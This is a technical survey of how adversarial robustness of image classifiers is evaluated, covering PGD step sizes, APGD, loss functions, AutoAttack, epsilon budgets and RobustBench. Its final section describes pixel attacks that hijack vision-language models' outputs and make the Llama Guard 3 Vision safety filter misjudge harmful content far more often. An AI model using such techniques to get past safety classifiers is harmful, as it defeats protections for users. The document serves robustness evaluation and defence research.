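Longer runs exposed many weak defences, but two attacks with the same number of steps can give results tens of percentage points apart. The step size, loss function and target class all change an attack's strength without adding gradient computations. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared step sizes and losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Every attack ran for 100 iterations from each of five starting points, or 500 gradients per image.

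### Step sizes at equal cost

The table gives accuracy under attack for three of the CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. All the attacks use cross-entropy loss. APGD is Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which sets its step size automatically.

| Network | Momentum | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al., extra unlabelled data | no | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.47% |
| | yes | 61.98% | 61.79% | 61.84% | |
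| Shafahi et al., "free" adversarial training | no | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
| | yes | 43.63% | 44.50% | 47.07% | |
| Zhang and Wang, feature scattering | no | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| | yes | 67.40% | 66.50% | 61.15% | |

On the network of Carmon and colleagues, momentum lowers accuracy by 0.03 points at the smallest step, 0.07 at the middle one and 1.31 at the largest. The update explains why the largest step benefits most. With P for projection and clipping, α for the step size and g for the gradient at xₖ, it is

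uₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · sign(g))

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75 · (uₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

Without momentum, a step of 2ε moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one edge of its range, wherever it started, so the attack tries only corners of the ball. If a pixel has just moved from −ε to +ε and its gradient turns negative, plain PGD moves it back to −ε. With momentum, it moves by 0.75 · (−2ε) + 0.25 · 2ε = −ε, to the middle of its range. At a step of ε/10, momentum has little to correct, and 100 steps are enough to cross the ball five times.

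In white-box attacks, then, momentum mostly makes up for a badly chosen step size. With a sensible step size, it fooled this network on at most seven more images in 10,000, far less than the gains from MI-FGSM in transfer attacks. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) also found a small effect. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, momentum lowered accuracy from 55.46% to 55.25% in a single 100-step run. Both tests used an update that carries over part of the image's last move, not MI-FGSM itself, which accumulates gradients. But the results fit the earlier finding that momentum reaches an adversarial input in fewer steps, since the slower attack has usually caught up after 100 steps.

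No single step size is best for every network. The smallest step is the strongest on the "free" network, where the largest leaves accuracy 4.4 points higher. On the feature-scattering network, the largest step is the strongest by about ten points. An evaluator who tried only ε/10 on that network would have reported 67.38% accuracy, compared with 36.64% under Croce and Hein's full set of attacks. Croce and Hein think such defences alter the loss so that following its gradient closely does not work, and that PGD with very large steps succeeds as a kind of informed random search.

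### Auto-PGD

APGD (Auto-PGD) uses the momentum update above and chooses α as it goes:

1. Start with α = 2ε.
2. At each of a series of checkpoints, halve α if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
3. Also halve α if it stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.
4. After halving α, return to the image with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

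With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If 16 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, α falls from 2ε to ε, but if 17 do, it stays at 2ε. If ε is 8 brightness levels and the attack halves α at every checkpoint, the final step size is a sixteenth of a level. The attack searches the whole ball with large early steps, then uses smaller ones to get closer to whatever maximum it has found.

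APGD's checkpoints are fixed fractions of the total number of iterations, so a longer run also explores for longer. Croce and Hein ran APGD for between 25 and 1,000 iterations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and the longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but ended higher. They also ran PGD with seven fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. Its loss levelled off at a lower value after a few iterations, except with the very smallest steps, where it kept rising but ended no higher. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of a fixed-step attack's strength.

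On 32 of the 43 models, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy more than any of the six fixed-step versions of PGD. Most of the exceptions resemble the feature-scattering network in having a misleading gradient and an optimal step size of 2ε.

### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

A better step-size rule doesn't help if the gradient is zero. As the network becomes more confident, the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits shrink until the computer rounds them to zero.

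Yu and Xu worked out when rounding makes the gradient vanish. Let Δ be the largest logit minus the second largest. The probabilities of the wrong classes depend on e^(−Δ), which rounds to zero once Δ exceeds about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in the usual 32-bit arithmetic and 744 in 64-bit arithmetic. The derivative for the true logit, p(y) − 1, rounds to zero at a smaller Δ. In 32-bit arithmetic, p(y) rounds to 1 when Δ reaches about 17. Beyond that, the attack still raises the wrong logits but no longer lowers the true one.

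One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's collection, from a 2019 paper on neural level sets, produces largest logits that exceed the next largest by thousands. It classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy under cross-entropy attacks was 78.94% for every step size, with and without momentum, and for APGD. Croce and Hein then divided all the logits by a constant of up to 1,000. This cannot change any predicted label, but it restored the gradient, and PGD found many more adversarial inputs. The network's accuracy under the full set of attacks is 40.22%.

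Other loss functions avoid the exponentials. The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner had proposed in 2016, is

margin(x, y) = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z(y)

It is positive exactly when the network is wrong, and its derivative is always −1 for the true logit and +1 for the strongest wrong one. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask this gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the largest logit and the third largest:

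DLR(x, y) = (max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z(y)) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For logits of 3, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the cross-entropy loss is 0.17, the margin is −2 and the DLR is −0.67. If the network multiplies its logits by 100, the margin becomes −200 and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, but the DLR is still −0.67.

The next table shows average accuracy over the 43 models. The fixed-step column is for PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, the fixed-step version that was best on the most models.

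| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

All six figures are for attacks using 500 gradients per image. Changing the loss lowered average accuracy by four to five and a half points, and automatic step sizes lowered it by one to two. The effect of the loss varied widely between models. Three models, including the level-set network, account for about three quarters of the gap between cross-entropy and margin under APGD. On the network of Carmon and colleagues, the margin loss lowered accuracy by only one point, from 61.47% with cross-entropy to 60.48%. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it did a point worse than cross-entropy. DLR is the safer of the two newer losses, because it was never more than five points worse than the margin loss and was 21 points better on one of Wang and Zhang's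 networks.

### Rescaled logits and the rounding explanation

Underflow does not account for every case in which cross-entropy does badly. Yu and Xu found that the leads stayed below 10 on the TRADES network and below 1 on another defence, hypersphere embedding, far from the 32-bit threshold. PGD with cross-entropy still overestimated the robustness of both. They blamed rounding errors, which are smallest relative to the gradient when the lead is about 1 and grow as it approaches zero. Their loss, MIFPE (minimising the impact of floating-point errors), divides the logits by the current lead before applying cross-entropy:

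MIFPE(z, y) = L(z / Δ, y)

The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, as do logits of 300, 100 and 0.

They tested each loss with one 100-step run, using momentum and a step size that fell steadily from 2ε. The last column is the lowest accuracy then listed on RobustBench, the public leaderboard.

| CIFAR-10 network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
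|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled data | 61.60% | 60.47% | 60.67% | 59.72% | 59.53% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| ResNet-50, PGD training | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.25% |

With 100 gradients, MIFPE came within 0.6 points of the lowest known robust accuracy on all five networks. On the TRADES network, changing the loss lowered robust accuracy by two points, about ten times as much as momentum did.

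However, rounding is probably not the main reason. Yu and Xu repeated their tests in 64-bit arithmetic, which has a rounding error hundreds of millions of times smaller than 32-bit arithmetic, and accuracy under PGD hardly changed. They conclude that higher precision does not solve the problem.

Rescaling also changes which wrong classes the attack pushes towards, and this may matter more. Suppose three wrong classes trail the true one by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Cross-entropy divides its upward push among them almost evenly, at 40%, 33% and 27%. After MIFPE multiplies the logits by ten, the nearest class gets 87% of the push, which is sensible when one more small move would change the label. Rescaling has the opposite effect on a confident prediction. If the classes trail by 8, 9 and 10, the nearest gets 67% of the push before rescaling and 38% after, so the attack pushes towards several classes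 while it is still far from the boundary.

Yu and Xu returned to the problem with three colleagues in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which derives the scale that minimises an upper bound on the relative error and recomputes it at every step instead of fixing the lead at 1. For an image that the network still classifies correctly, they choose the factor c that maximises c · (1 − p(y)), where p(y) is computed from the rescaled logits cz. This makes the rescaled lead about 1.28 when there are two classes, but with more classes it depends on all the logits. The new loss improved on MIFPE by at most about 0.2 points, often not at all, and did slightly worse on both ImageNet networks. The small gain suggests that rounding error was not what limited MIFPE's performance.

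### Attacking each wrong class in turn

Every untargeted loss has to decide, at each step, which wrong class to approach. A bad early decision can waste the whole run, even if the logits are perfectly linear. Let d be the change to a single pixel as a fraction of ε, and suppose that the margins of two wrong classes over the true one are

A: −1 + 0.9d

B: −2 − 2.2d

At the clean image, class A is closer than class B to winning, and both the margin loss and cross-entropy increase d. The attack stops at d = 1, where A is still 0.1 short. Class B would have won by 0.2 at d = −1. A random start helps the margin loss only if it lands below d = −0.32, where B overtakes A, which happens about one time in three.

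The MultiTargeted attack, which Gowal and colleagues introduced in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, avoids the decision by running PGD once for each wrong class t, with z(t) − z(y) as the loss. The order in which one takes two maxima does not matter:

max over δ of max over t of (z(t) − z(y)) = max over t of max over δ of (z(t) − z(y))

If the logits are linear throughout the ball, each inner problem on the right has a constant gradient. PGD then finds the exact solution to each problem, provided its steps can cross the ball, and the best result across the runs is the best perturbation in the whole ball. Deep networks are not linear, so PGD is not guaranteed to find that perturbation, but adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are close to linear near their inputs.

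MultiTargeted needs more gradients when there are more classes. At 100 steps per target class, it takes 900 gradients per image for ten classes and 99,900 for 1,000. An attack on one fixed target, such as PGD_LL, takes 100, but MultiTargeted includes that same run, so from the same starting point the single-target attack can never succeed where MultiTargeted fails. Extra restarts don't remove this disadvantage, because in the example an attack aimed at A fails from every starting point, while an attack aimed at B succeeds from every one.

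Croce and Hein compared untargeted APGD with a targeted version, using the DLR loss for both. For the targeted version, they replaced z₍₃₎ in the denominator, z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, with the average of the third and fourth largest logits. Without this change, if the target were the third-ranked class and the network still classified the image correctly, the numerator z(y) − z(t) would equal the denominator, so the loss would be constant at −1 and have no gradient.

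The targeted attack ran once for each of the nine highest-ranked wrong classes, and the untargeted attack had five restarts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack reduced accuracy more in 35 of 36 cases. The gap was 1.1 points on Carmon and colleagues' network (59.54% accuracy under the targeted attack and 60.64% under the untargeted one) and almost 12 points on the feature-scattering network. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

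The comparison was unequal, since nine runs take 900 gradients and five take 500. But on the same network from Carmon and colleagues, going from one cross-entropy run to five added 400 gradients and lowered accuracy by only 0.27 points. Trying different targets was therefore a better use of computation than adding random starts.

For ImageNet, nine targets are less than 1% of the wrong classes. Using only nine keeps the attack to 900 gradient computations but loses the guarantee, even for a linear network.

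### AutoAttack and the published figures

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, with all settings fixed in advance:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss (APGD-T), with 100 steps for each of nine targets.
- FAB, also with 100 steps for each of nine targets. It looks for the smallest change that alters the label, by repeatedly approximating the boundary between two classes as flat, and succeeds if that change is within ε.
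- Square Attack, a black-box attack based on random search, with 5,000 queries.

The total is at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image, although later papers often put it at 4,900 iterations.

They ran AutoAttack on 49 models with no random component, and all but one had lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its creators had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. Models trained with ordinary PGD or a close variant usually lost between two and five points, so their original PGD evaluations had been reasonably good. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. Two of Wang and Zhang's networks, which had seemed far more robust, fell from 58.6% to 29.35% and from 66.9% to 26.93%.

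Three of the four parts failed badly on at least one model. Cross-entropy APGD left 89.48% accuracy on a network that APGD-T reduced to zero. FAB did not fool k-Winners-Take-All on any image, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%. APGD-T was the most reliable part and was never more than 12 points worse than the best of the four.

The results for the network of Carmon and colleagues show the effect of each improvement. All except the MIFPE figure come from Croce and Hein.

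| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy, step ε/4 | 500 | 61.86% |
| The same with momentum | 500 | 61.79% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 61.74% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 500 | 61.47% |
| APGD, margin loss | 500 | 60.48% |
| PGD, MIFPE | 100 | 59.72% |
| APGD-T | 900 | 59.54% |
| AutoAttack | up to 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | 59.53% |

One run of APGD was stronger than five runs of PGD with the best fixed step. A single MIFPE run was stronger than attacks that used 500 gradients with any of the older losses. After APGD-T had run, the other attacks in AutoAttack found an adversarial example for one more image in 10,000.

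*Less is More?*, a 2025 study by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, measured how much each part of AutoAttack contributes on newer models. They ran growing portions of the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 against three robust models and one that relies on gradient masking. The table shows attack success rates, and running times for the wide residual network.

| Attacks run | Wide residual network | Small ResNet | Transformer | Masked gradients | Time |
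|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% | 74 s |
| + APGD-T | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% | 556 s |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% | 1,258 s |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 2,449 s |

On the three robust models, the last two parts took over three quarters of the time and found at most one more image. Random starts also made almost no difference on these models, typically one image in a thousand or less. On the model with masked gradients, Square Attack added 11 points. Melis and colleagues suggest that the full sequence is not worth the time it takes for models without masking. But an evaluator rarely knows beforehand whether a new defence masks its gradients, and Square Attack is one way to find out. Four models are also a small sample. FAB was the strongest single part on several of the 2019 networks, including both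 of Wang and Zhang's.

### Strong attacks with 100 gradients

Since APGD-T does most of the work on robust models, recent research has looked for a single run that matches its nine. The Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2025, is one attempt. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, take the margin between probabilities instead of logits:

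probability margin = max over i ≠ y of pᵢ − p(y)

Its gradient is a weighted sum of the untargeted cross-entropy gradient, with weight p(y), and the gradient towards the strongest wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. As that probability rises relative to p(y), the attack concentrates more on the wrong class, much as MIFPE does near the boundary.

PMA runs in two stages. For the first 25 of its 100 steps, it uses only one of the two terms in its loss, either raising the highest wrong-class probability or lowering the true-class probability, and it switches between them from one restart to the next. It uses the full loss for the other 75 steps. The step size falls from 2ε to nearly zero within each stage, so it returns to 2ε at the start of the second.

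The tests covered 29 leading models from RobustBench. With 100 steps of ordinary PGD, the probability margin beat cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on every model. Its lead over the best of the three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points and was largest on ImageNet. That comparison omits MIFPE, and in another of the paper's tables, PGD with MIFPE is stronger than PGD with the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models, usually by about half a point. PMA as a whole beats PGD with MIFPE, so much of its strength must come from the two stages. PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every model in about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. PMA followed by APGD-T was slightly stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 models and took a quarter of the time.

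Like cross-entropy, the probability margin has zero gradient when the true class leads by so much that the probabilities of all the wrong classes round to zero. None of the 29 models seems to have had this problem, but the level-set network would.

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, ESANN 2026) changes APGD even less. Its basic hybrid computes the first gradient with cross-entropy and all later ones with DLR. Because APGD's first step is 2ε long, the first gradient moves nearly every pixel to an edge of its range and determines where the DLR search begins. This may be why such a small change has a visible effect. A second version, A+, adds a few steps that push the image away from the class currently ranked tenth, then switches to DLR once the choice of that class stabilizes. Using DLR first and then cross-entropy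 worked much worse.

Both papers tested the same CIFAR-10 network, a wide residual network trained on extra images from a diffusion model. The network is 92.44% accurate on clean images. The figures are from Al-Najjar and Jelasity, except those for PMA, MIFPE, the probability margin and AutoAttack.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 70.28% |
| APGD, DLR | 100 | 68.23% |
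| PGD, probability margin | 100 | 68.10% |
| Hybrid APGD, basic version | 100 | 67.67% |
| PGD, MIFPE | 100 | 67.51% |
| Hybrid APGD, A+ | 100 | 67.44% |
| PMA | 100 | 67.33% |
| APGD-T | 900 | 67.29% |
| AutoAttack | up to 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | 67.31% |

With 100 gradients, the choice of loss and starting point changes the result by almost three points. APGD-T uses 800 more gradients and improves on PMA by 0.04 points. A+ took 275 seconds to run and APGD-T took 1,938.

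The last few rows are too close to rank. AutoAttack includes APGD-T, so it should never leave accuracy higher than APGD-T does, but here it does by two images in 10,000. The two papers ran their attacks separately and from different random starts. PMA alone beat AutoAttack on two CIFAR-10 models, but the gaps of 0.03 points are also too small to rank the attacks. The gap was larger on a model that mixes the outputs of two classifiers, where running PMA and 16 other attacks in sequence lowered accuracy to 67.07%, compared with 68.06% for AutoAttack. AutoAttack, the standard test, can therefore miss adversarial inputs for about 100 images in 10,000.

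### The same attack in different libraries

All these comparisons depend on the software running the attack as its inventors described it. *AttackBench* (2024) tested this by ranking implementations as well as attacks. It scores each one by its optimality, meaning how closely its results across different budgets follow the best that any tested attack achieved. For APGD on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of all pixel changes, the original code scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored 26%. The gap may be smaller under the limits that most papers use, because projection is more complicated for ℓ1 than for ℓ∞. Readers of a paper that reports APGD results usually cannot tell which implementation produced them.

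The benchmark's rankings agree with the step-size results of 2020. No attack that came first in a category used a fixed step size. Nearly all the leading attacks normalised the gradient, so that its raw size did not affect the step length, and only a few used momentum. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), reports that the benchmark covered 102 attacks on nine networks and lists APGD among the four attacks that did consistently well on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

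Some of the faults were coding errors. For example, the original code for the Brendel & Bethge attack crashes if any image in the batch is still correctly classified after the attack has chosen its starting points. An evaluator will notice a crash, but a weak implementation of APGD finishes normally and makes the model appear robust.

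## Epsilon budgets and what a robustness figure means at each size

Robust accuracy depends on ε at least as much as on the attack. Researchers chose the usual ε values partly by looking at images and partly by copying earlier papers.

### Where the usual values come from

Kurakin and colleagues tried budgets from 2 to 128 brightness levels on ImageNet, then kept later experiments to at most 16 because people see such changes only as slight noise, if at all, and because their attacks already caused plenty of errors within that limit. Sixteen levels then became the usual ImageNet maximum. The 2017 competition allowed no more than that, and three of the ImageNet defences of 2017 and 2018 were designed for a budget of 16/255.

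Mądry and colleagues made budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 standard. They wanted the set of allowed changes to reflect how similar two images look, but the main text of their paper doesn't explain why they chose those limits. Carlini and colleagues later gave a partial reason for the difference. People can often still read an MNIST digit after changes of 0.3, whereas changes of 0.2 make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. That justifies a smaller budget for photographs, but 6/255 or 12/255 would fit the argument as well as 8/255.

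The standard budget for ImageNet is now 4/255, a quarter of the old maximum of 16/255, and this seems to be a convention. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses 4/255 as its reference value and calls the practice of testing at one budget arbitrary. Models are easier to tell apart at the smaller budget. Under untargeted attack at 16/255, the two adversarially trained ResNet-152 networks that Wang and Zhang compared kept only about 7% accuracy. At 4/255, the ten ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues tested range from 27.7% to 53.9%. Because the budget has changed, an ImageNet figure from 2018 and one from 2026 usually describe different tests.

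### Why accuracy should never rise with ε

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes a model misclassify image x, with d(x) = 0 if the model is already wrong. Then

robust accuracy at ε = share of test images with d(x) > ε

Suppose the smallest perturbations that make a classifier mislabel five images are 0, 2, 5, 5 and 12 levels. Robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0, which is the clean accuracy, 60% at ε = 4, 20% at ε = 8 and zero at ε = 16. An image that can be mislabeled at one ε can also be mislabeled at every larger ε, so robust accuracy never rises as ε grows.

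Accuracy measured under PGD can rise as ε grows, although true robust accuracy cannot. Evaluators normally start a fresh run for each budget, often with a step size proportional to ε, and the run at 8 levels can miss an adversarial input that the run at 4 levels found. In the 2016 ImageNet tests, accuracy under the one-step least-likely attack rose from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. The checklist of Carlini and colleagues includes raising ε to catch such failures. The evaluator can correct part of the error by counting the adversarial images found at smaller budgets, since they are also allowed at larger ones. Accuracy that falls as ε grows is only weak evidence that the attack works, because the attack can still miss adversarial inputs at every budget.

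Some robustness figures are impossible for any model, because an attacker with ε of 0.5 or more on the 0 to 1 scale can turn every image the same mid-grey. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 under FGSM. At that budget, the attacker can set any pixel to any value between 0.3 and 0.7, and so can replace any image with a faded copy of any other.

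Carlini and colleagues note that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so nobody can credibly claim a median ℓ2 robustness beyond that.

### Accuracy at budgets other than the training one

Mądry and colleagues trained each network at one epsilon budget and then ran PGD against it at many. At smaller budgets, accuracy was at least as high as at the training budget. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just beyond its training budget of 0.3. They mention no such drop for CIFAR-10.

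The pixel thresholds in the MNIST network's first layer may explain the drop, since a threshold can cancel a change completely until the change is large enough to cross it. The network's 89% at ε = 0.3 was a good result, but it gave almost no information about slightly larger changes, so testing only at 0.3 would have missed the drop.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) argued that papers should report whole curves rather than single figures. They ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. To plot accuracy against ε, they used repeated halving to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded on each image. Seven halvings of a range from 0 to 32 levels locate that budget to within a quarter of a level. For I-FGSM, they used 20 steps of 0.15ε at each budget, enough to cross the ε-ball one and a half times.

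The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models under I-FGSM. The last column gives the median size of the smallest successful changes, which is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Median change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, ordinary training | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.5 |
| DeepDefense | 79.7% | 0.0% | 0.3 |
| Convex (certified training at 2/255) | 66.3% | 34.3% | 4.1 |
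| PGD training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 7.7 |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 9.4 |

At 8/255 the first two models look equally bad, but the medians suggest that DeepDefense broke under changes about half as large as those that broke the undefended network. However, DeepDefense used a much simpler architecture.

The networks in the last two rows swap places twice as ε grows. The PGD-trained network is 2.4 points ahead on clean images, TRADES leads by 8.5 points at 8/255 and still leads at ε = 0.05, and PGD training is ahead again by ε = 0.15. Dong and colleagues concluded that a comparison at one budget cannot establish that one defence is better than another. The first swap matters to anyone who expects few attacks, because most of the images they classify will be clean. The second matters less because an ε of 0.15 is 38 levels, nearly five times the budget both networks trained for and not far below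 the 0.2 at which most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable.

A curve built from the smallest successful change to each image cannot rise as the budget grows. Once the attack succeeds at one budget, the image is counted as broken at every larger one, even if the attack would fail there. Dong and colleagues do not discuss this drawback. Evaluators who want to use a rise as a warning sign also need separate runs at fixed budgets.

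Dong and colleagues' second kind of curve plots accuracy against the number of iterations or queries at a fixed ε. It is more useful for checking whether the attack had converged than for comparing defences. They call a defence that falls to zero after 100 iterations more resistant than one that falls after 10, but both have a robust accuracy of zero. The first has only slowed the attack down, as adversarial logit pairing did.

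*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a larger follow-up from the same group, also plots accuracy against ε and includes AutoAttack. Most papers still report accuracy at only one ε budget.

### Rankings over the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues tested how much the choice of ε affects rankings of recent models. They ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model on 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each. On ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places in the ranking as the ℓ∞ budget varied. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 moved at least five places as the ℓ2 budget varied.

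Changes in ranking matter less for the usual ℓ∞ test than these counts suggest. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the reference budget. Much of the reshuffling probably happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy still strongly affects the ranking, or among nearly tied models. For example, the top three ImageNet models at 4/255 score 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%, a spread of nine images.

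To rank models without choosing a budget, they compare areas under the curves:

defence optimality index = area under the model's curve / area under the frontier curve

The frontier is an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the best real model in the pool for that image. The area under a curve equals the average of d(x), which is 4.8 levels for the five images in the earlier example. By this measure, the ImageNet model by Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues drops from first place at 4/255 to fourth. On CIFAR-10, a network by Gowal and colleagues moves up to first from third place at 8/255, where it is 1.3 points behind the leaders.

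An average of this kind still gives robustness to large, visible changes as much weight as robustness to small ones, which a user might not want. If the most robust image in the example needed a change of 22 levels instead of 12, the average would rise from 4.8 to 6.8, while accuracy at 8 levels would stay at 20%. Scionis and colleagues accept that the area does not show where along the curve a model is strong, and advise users to look at the budgets that matter to them. Their attacks all need gradients, so the curves may also overstate the robustness of a model with masked gradients.

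### RobustBench

The public leaderboard RobustBench fixes the attack conditions, and its main CIFAR-10 list uses untargeted attacks at 8/255. The organisers run AutoAttack on every entry and restrict which models may enter, to keep out defences that only make gradient attacks ineffective. To stop researchers from tuning defences to AutoAttack, Croce and colleagues also invite outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it may have overestimated robustness.

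The leaderboard, which now covers more than 120 models, shows the lowest accuracy that anyone has established for each, whichever attack found it. One of the top three CIFAR-10 networks in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 91.10%. Its accuracy was 65.88% under AutoAttack and 65.87% in the original evaluation, which added MultiTargeted, so the leaderboard used the second figure.

In tests that Scionis and colleagues published in July 2026, the best AutoAttack results were 67.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which two networks reached, and 53.9% on ImageNet at 4/255. They tested only a selection of networks, so these are not records. The diffusion-trained CIFAR-10 network that recent papers used to compare 100-step attacks has a similar score, with 92.4% accuracy on clean images and 67.3% under AutoAttack. Changes of at most 8 levels can therefore still turn such a network's correct answers into wrong ones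 on about a quarter of all test images. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network lost about half of its correct answers this way.

Robust accuracy is unlikely to reach 100%. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, and if some images in the epsilon ball really look like another class, no model can be right on all of them.

### Vision-language models

PGD also works on models that answer questions about pictures in text. The attacker computes the gradient of the text output's loss with respect to the pixels. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tests PGD on two models with public weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. The attack was untargeted and white-box, and changed only the images in 500 image-question pairs from VQA v2, a standard question-answering dataset. It ran from 5 steps at ε = 2/255 to 30 steps at 255/255. An answer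 counted as correct if it matched a human answer or if one contained the other.

| ε | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The figures do not support Fox and colleagues' claim that Llama is the more robust of the two models because it lost fewer percentage points at large budgets. Llama's accuracy rose from 32.4% at 4/255 to 37.4% at 128/255, which cannot happen under an ideal attack, and the rise is slightly larger than their margin of error of 3 to 4 points. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the picture with any other, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Some questions are easy to guess without the image, but an attacker with a free choice of image should be able to mislead a model that uses the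 image at all.

The number of steps cannot explain the failure at the largest budget, because 30 steps of 16 levels are enough to cross the whole brightness range. The models ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which could have weakened the attack because small gradients vanish sooner. The loss in the paper's update formula could also have weakened it. That loss depends on the image and the question but not on the correct answer, so the attack may not have optimized directly against that answer.

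Llama's starting accuracy is also a problem. Fox and colleagues measured 42.8%, while Meta reports 75.2% on the full data set, and they attribute the gap mainly to details of their own set-up, such as the prompt format. At 8/255, the budget most image papers use, Llama lost 23% of the answers it had originally got right and LLaVA lost 10%, which reverses their ranking at that budget.

Earlier attacks that Fox and colleagues cite did far more damage. In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey's group used targeted PGD with budgets between 1/255 and 64/255 to make a LLaVA model produce chosen outputs, and succeeded more than 80% of the time. Schlarmann and Hein (2023) controlled the captions of another open model, OpenFlamingo, at 1/255. In Meta's own tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens images and text for harmful content, PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content the model misjudged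 from 21% to 70%. The tasks differ, but forcing a chosen output is normally harder than spoiling an answer, so LLaVA's loss of 8.4 points at 8/255 is best read as a minimum for the damage possible at that budget.

### The dispute over norm-bounded budgets

The ℓ∞ norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no visible difference, but it can change values along a sharp black-and-white edge by the full 255 levels. A pattern of 8 levels is easier to see on a clear sky than on grass, although its ℓ∞ size is the same. Mądry and colleagues called better notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for research.

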